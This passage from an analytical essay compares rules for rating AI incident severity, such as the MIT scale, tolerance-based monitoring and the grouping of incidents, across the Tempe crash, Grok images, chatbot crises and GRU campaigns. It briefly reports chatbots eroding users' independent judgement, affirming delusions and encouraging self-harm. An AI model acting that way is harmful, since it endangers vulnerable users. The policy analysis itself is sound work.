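The MIT scale partly avoids this problem by rating the activity. Level 2 for democratic norms includes "widespread misinformation campaigns", so a widespread campaign qualifies even if it persuaded nobody. Level 3 would take evidence of an effect, because it requires systematic voter suppression or the undermining of institutions. Someone who rated the GRU's campaign by what it presumably hoped to achieve could easily reach level 3 or 4.

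Gomez and colleagues leave intention out of their criteria because officials can rarely establish it in the first days. They note that the World Health Organization's reporting rules apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks. The influence campaigns still qualified for escalation because they shared a pattern, crossed borders and, in the researchers' judgement, did irreversible damage. That last judgement seems premature because nobody has shown how large the damage was.

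Companies may be unable to supply the missing evidence. Gomez and Machado report in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and investigative journalists detected them.

### Harm with no beginning or end

Gomez and colleagues call the chatbot crises a standing condition, meaning a continuing harm that affects many people and that no single event starts or ends. Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude provides another example. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had the potential for severe "disempowerment", roughly a loss of the user's independent judgement, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

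Rules written for discrete incidents don't work well for ongoing, widespread social harm. Chatbot users live in almost every country, so this kind of harm from chatbots always meets a criterion for harm that crosses borders. If meeting that criterion triggers an international response, the response will never end, but if it doesn't, there will never be an international response to the harm.

The Grok images fit the description less well. The surge lasted about nine days, so a database can record it like any other incident, although people also make sexual deepfakes the rest of the year.

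Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring for standing conditions. Officials would respond to an unusual change in a harm, not to its mere presence. Banks already handle fraud this way, expecting some losses every month and investigating when losses exceed a preset limit. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable.

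To apply this to AI, companies would first have to agree on definitions, since OpenAI's measure of signs of psychosis and Anthropic's measure of disempowerment overlap but differ. They would then have to measure the agreed harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, somebody would have to set the limits, such as a sudden rise above the baseline or a smaller rise that lasts for months.

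The proposal is sensible, but its results depend heavily on details that are easy to get wrong, such as whether the limit applies to a rate or a total. In the estimates for suicidal conversations, a limit on the share of bad responses would have shown an improvement in 2025, while a limit on their number would have triggered an alarm. Both results would have been correct, so regulators should probably set both limits.

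The choice of baseline also affects which harms get investigated. Suppose officials investigate any rise of more than 20 percent on the previous year. A harm that grew by 10 percent every year would never trigger an investigation, but after ten years it would be 2.6 times as common. Comparing each year with a fixed starting point would catch this, though it would also treat the initial level of harm as normal.

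Estimates of rare harms are especially sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose a company's software flags 0.07 percent of users and half of these are false alarms, equal to 0.035 percent of all users. If an update raises the false alarms to 0.05 percent, the total rises by 21 percent to 0.085 percent. This exceeds the limit in the previous example, even though no user's health has changed. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on its figures.

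Developers alone hold most of the data, and they have little reason to volunteer it. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures but for only 2 percent of harms to social systems, such as damage to the information people rely on. In one case of social harm, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. The filings suggest that voluntary disclosure would leave out much of the social harm. They don't show what companies would tell a safety regulator if the law required it, because investors mainly want to know about threats to the company.

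There is also a moral objection to the "acceptable baselines" that Gomez and Machado want governments to define. The harms covered include non-consensual deepfakes, and many people would say that the acceptable number of those is zero. The European Union has banned AI systems that make such images, with no minimum number of victims. But a bank's tolerance for fraud doesn't make fraud legal, and the police can still pursue each case. A tolerance for deepfakes could work the same way, as long as officials use it only to decide when ordinary enforcement is no longer enough, and "alarm level" would be a better name for it.

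### Grouping related incidents

A single deepfake might rate a 2 or 3, so a higher rating depends on treating many images as one incident. Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a technical fault, a capability or a context. Financial regulators have a similar rule, and cybersecurity analysts routinely combine minor intrusions to identify a larger campaign.

The main objection to rating incidents as a group is that almost any harm becomes severe if the group is large enough. On the MIT scale, 100 separate incidents with one death each would each be rated 3, but the same deaths counted as one group would be rated 4. Whoever defines the group can therefore largely decide the rating, since the group could be "suicides after conversations with ChatGPT", "suicides after conversations with any chatbot" or "suicides involving the internet", each larger than the last.

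Grouping incidents also makes comparisons unfair unless analysts group every type of incident. Millions of Grok images, for example, should be compared with all automated-car crashes that share a cause. Comparing them with a single crash would be a misleading basis for concluding that image generators do more harm than automated cars.

When groups overlap, the same harm can be counted twice. Two of the ten incidents in the stress test, the Russian influence campaigns and the websites that seeded training data, include entry 968 in the AI Incident Database. The double counting didn't matter in a test of the rules, but it would inflate a yearly total.

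Paeth and colleagues argue that incident records will always involve uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm. Grouping incidents adds to this uncertainty, because the cause they are thought to share may be unconfirmed. A database could limit the effect by keeping a separate entry for each incident and linking these to a group entry with its own rating. Readers who disagreed with the grouping could then ignore it.

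### Adjusting for vulnerable victims

The same output can harm some users much more than others. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion may amuse a healthy user but endanger one with psychosis. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest raising an incident's severity when the victims are vulnerable. Developers already try to identify children and users at risk, but no existing scale accounts for victims' vulnerability.

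*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) shows why a count of injuries is a poor measure of harm to children. Of the 1,331 child-related AI incidents it covers, only 85 involve harm to a child's body or health, while 475 involve harm to a child's dignity, identity or representation, mostly through sexualised images, and 409 involve psychological harm.

However, none of the incidents has the code for anxiety or distress. Some children in the 1,331 incidents were almost certainly distressed. The news reports probably described what happened to them without saying how they felt, and the coders recorded only what was reported. If so, raising a severity rating because the victims were children would substitute for evidence of their distress, which may be reasonable while that evidence is missing.

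Once researchers have measured the harm, the adjustment would count it twice. If a child became more seriously ill than an adult would have, a good measure of illness already includes the difference.

Adding a level can also produce absurd results. One death is level 3 for physical harm, so adding a level because the victim was a child would put that death at level 4, alongside disasters that kill up to a million people. An adjustment would make more sense on a scale with meaningful ratios, where it could raise the score by a stated percentage.

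Deciding who is vulnerable is also difficult. Companies sometimes misjudge users' ages, and a database that recorded victims' psychiatric histories would invade their privacy. Recording broad facts that are already public, such as that some victims were minors, would usually be enough. The tracker's new category for child sexual exploitation does this for one kind of harm without changing the ratings of any other.

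### Four incidents under four rules

The next table applies MIT FutureTech's ten-category definitions to the three cases and to the 2018 crash in Tempe, in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The ratings are illustrative, not the tracker's own. They cover only harm that has reportedly happened, and a category with no reported harm also gets a 1.

| Category | Tempe crash | Grok images | Chatbot crises | GRU campaigns |
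|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Infrastructure damage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Property damage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Financial loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Environmental damage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toxic or malicious content | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Differential treatment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human and civil rights | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Democratic norms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

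Both 3s for physical harm are for deaths, although the chatbots are only alleged to have caused the deaths linked to them. The Grok images get a 3 for content because they resemble targeted harassment of thousands of people, and a 2 for differential treatment because users mostly targeted women. The chatbots' 3 for content depends on counting encouragement of self-harm as incitement to violence. The GRU's 2 for content is based on the assumption that at least thousands of people saw the false stories.

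These are the results under four rules:

| Rule | Tempe crash | Grok images | Chatbot crises | GRU campaigns | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 1 | None known | At least 2, alleged | None known | Chatbot crises |
| Highest category | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Three-way tie |
| Categories at level 3 or above | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Grok images |
| Full profile | Physical 3 | Content, rights and privacy 3; differential treatment 2 | Physical and content 3 | Content and democracy 2 | No overall answer |

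Which is worse, the crash or the images, depends on the rule. The crash is worse by deaths, the images are worse by number of categories, and the two tie by highest rating. The profile does not rank one above the other, because each is worse in at least one respect.

The tie is also less meaningful than it looks, because equal levels in different categories may not be equally bad. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used these definitions in a survey of 272 experts, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths assigned the same level.

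Counting categories of harm has its own bias towards incidents that fit several overlapping categories. One fake nude image can be harassment, a violation of rights and a breach of privacy, while a death counts only as physical harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *High Severity Multiple Categories* page reports that the number of incidents rated moderate or high in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Both an increase in such incidents and more reporting may have contributed to the rise.

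### Which conclusions survive

The GRU campaigns come last, or joint last, under all three rules that give a single result. This ranking depends on rating only demonstrated effects. If an analyst gave the campaigns a 4 for democratic norms because of what the GRU intended, they would have the highest rating of the four incidents. Even without that change, they have the worst rating for harm to democracy, so the full profile doesn't support calling them the least severe. On the older scale in the AI Incident Database, which includes disruption that nearly happened, they might tie with the Tempe crash as "severe".

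The only conclusion that holds under all four rules is that the chatbot crises were at least as severe as the Tempe crash. They have more deaths, an equal highest rating, more categories at level 3, and no category in which they rate lower. But this conclusion depends on what counts as one incident, because it compares a group of incidents with a single crash. American regulators have investigated more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance technology. Treating those as one incident would reverse the comparison of deaths, at least until somebody counts the deaths linked to chatbots more completely. Comparing the Tempe crash with one suicide would produce a tie.

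Some of the individual ratings are debatable too:

- **Grok, rights:** this would be a 4 if the images were a systematic violation of the rights of hundreds of thousands of women. Grok would then have the highest rating of the four.
- **Grok, privacy:** this would be a 1 if fake images don't count as a breach of privacy. Grok would then tie with the chatbots on the number of categories.
- **Chatbots, content:** this would be a 2 if encouraging self-harm isn't incitement. The chatbots would then tie with the Tempe crash on the number of categories.

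The tracker's three new categories would change the table less than one might hope. Suppose the Grok images and the chatbot crises each got a 3 for psychological harm, the images also got a 3 for child sexual exploitation, and the GRU campaigns got a 3 for epistemic harm. All four incidents would then have a highest rating of 3, so none would reach level 4. The images would count in five categories, the chatbot crises in three, and the crash and the campaigns in one each, which would widen Grok's lead.

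Severity also doesn't determine which incident most needs an international response. Gomez and colleagues' framework would probably discard the Tempe crash, because one death is below level 4 and Arizona could deal with a test car without help from abroad. The framework escalated the GRU campaigns, which are rated lower here, because no country could contain them alone.
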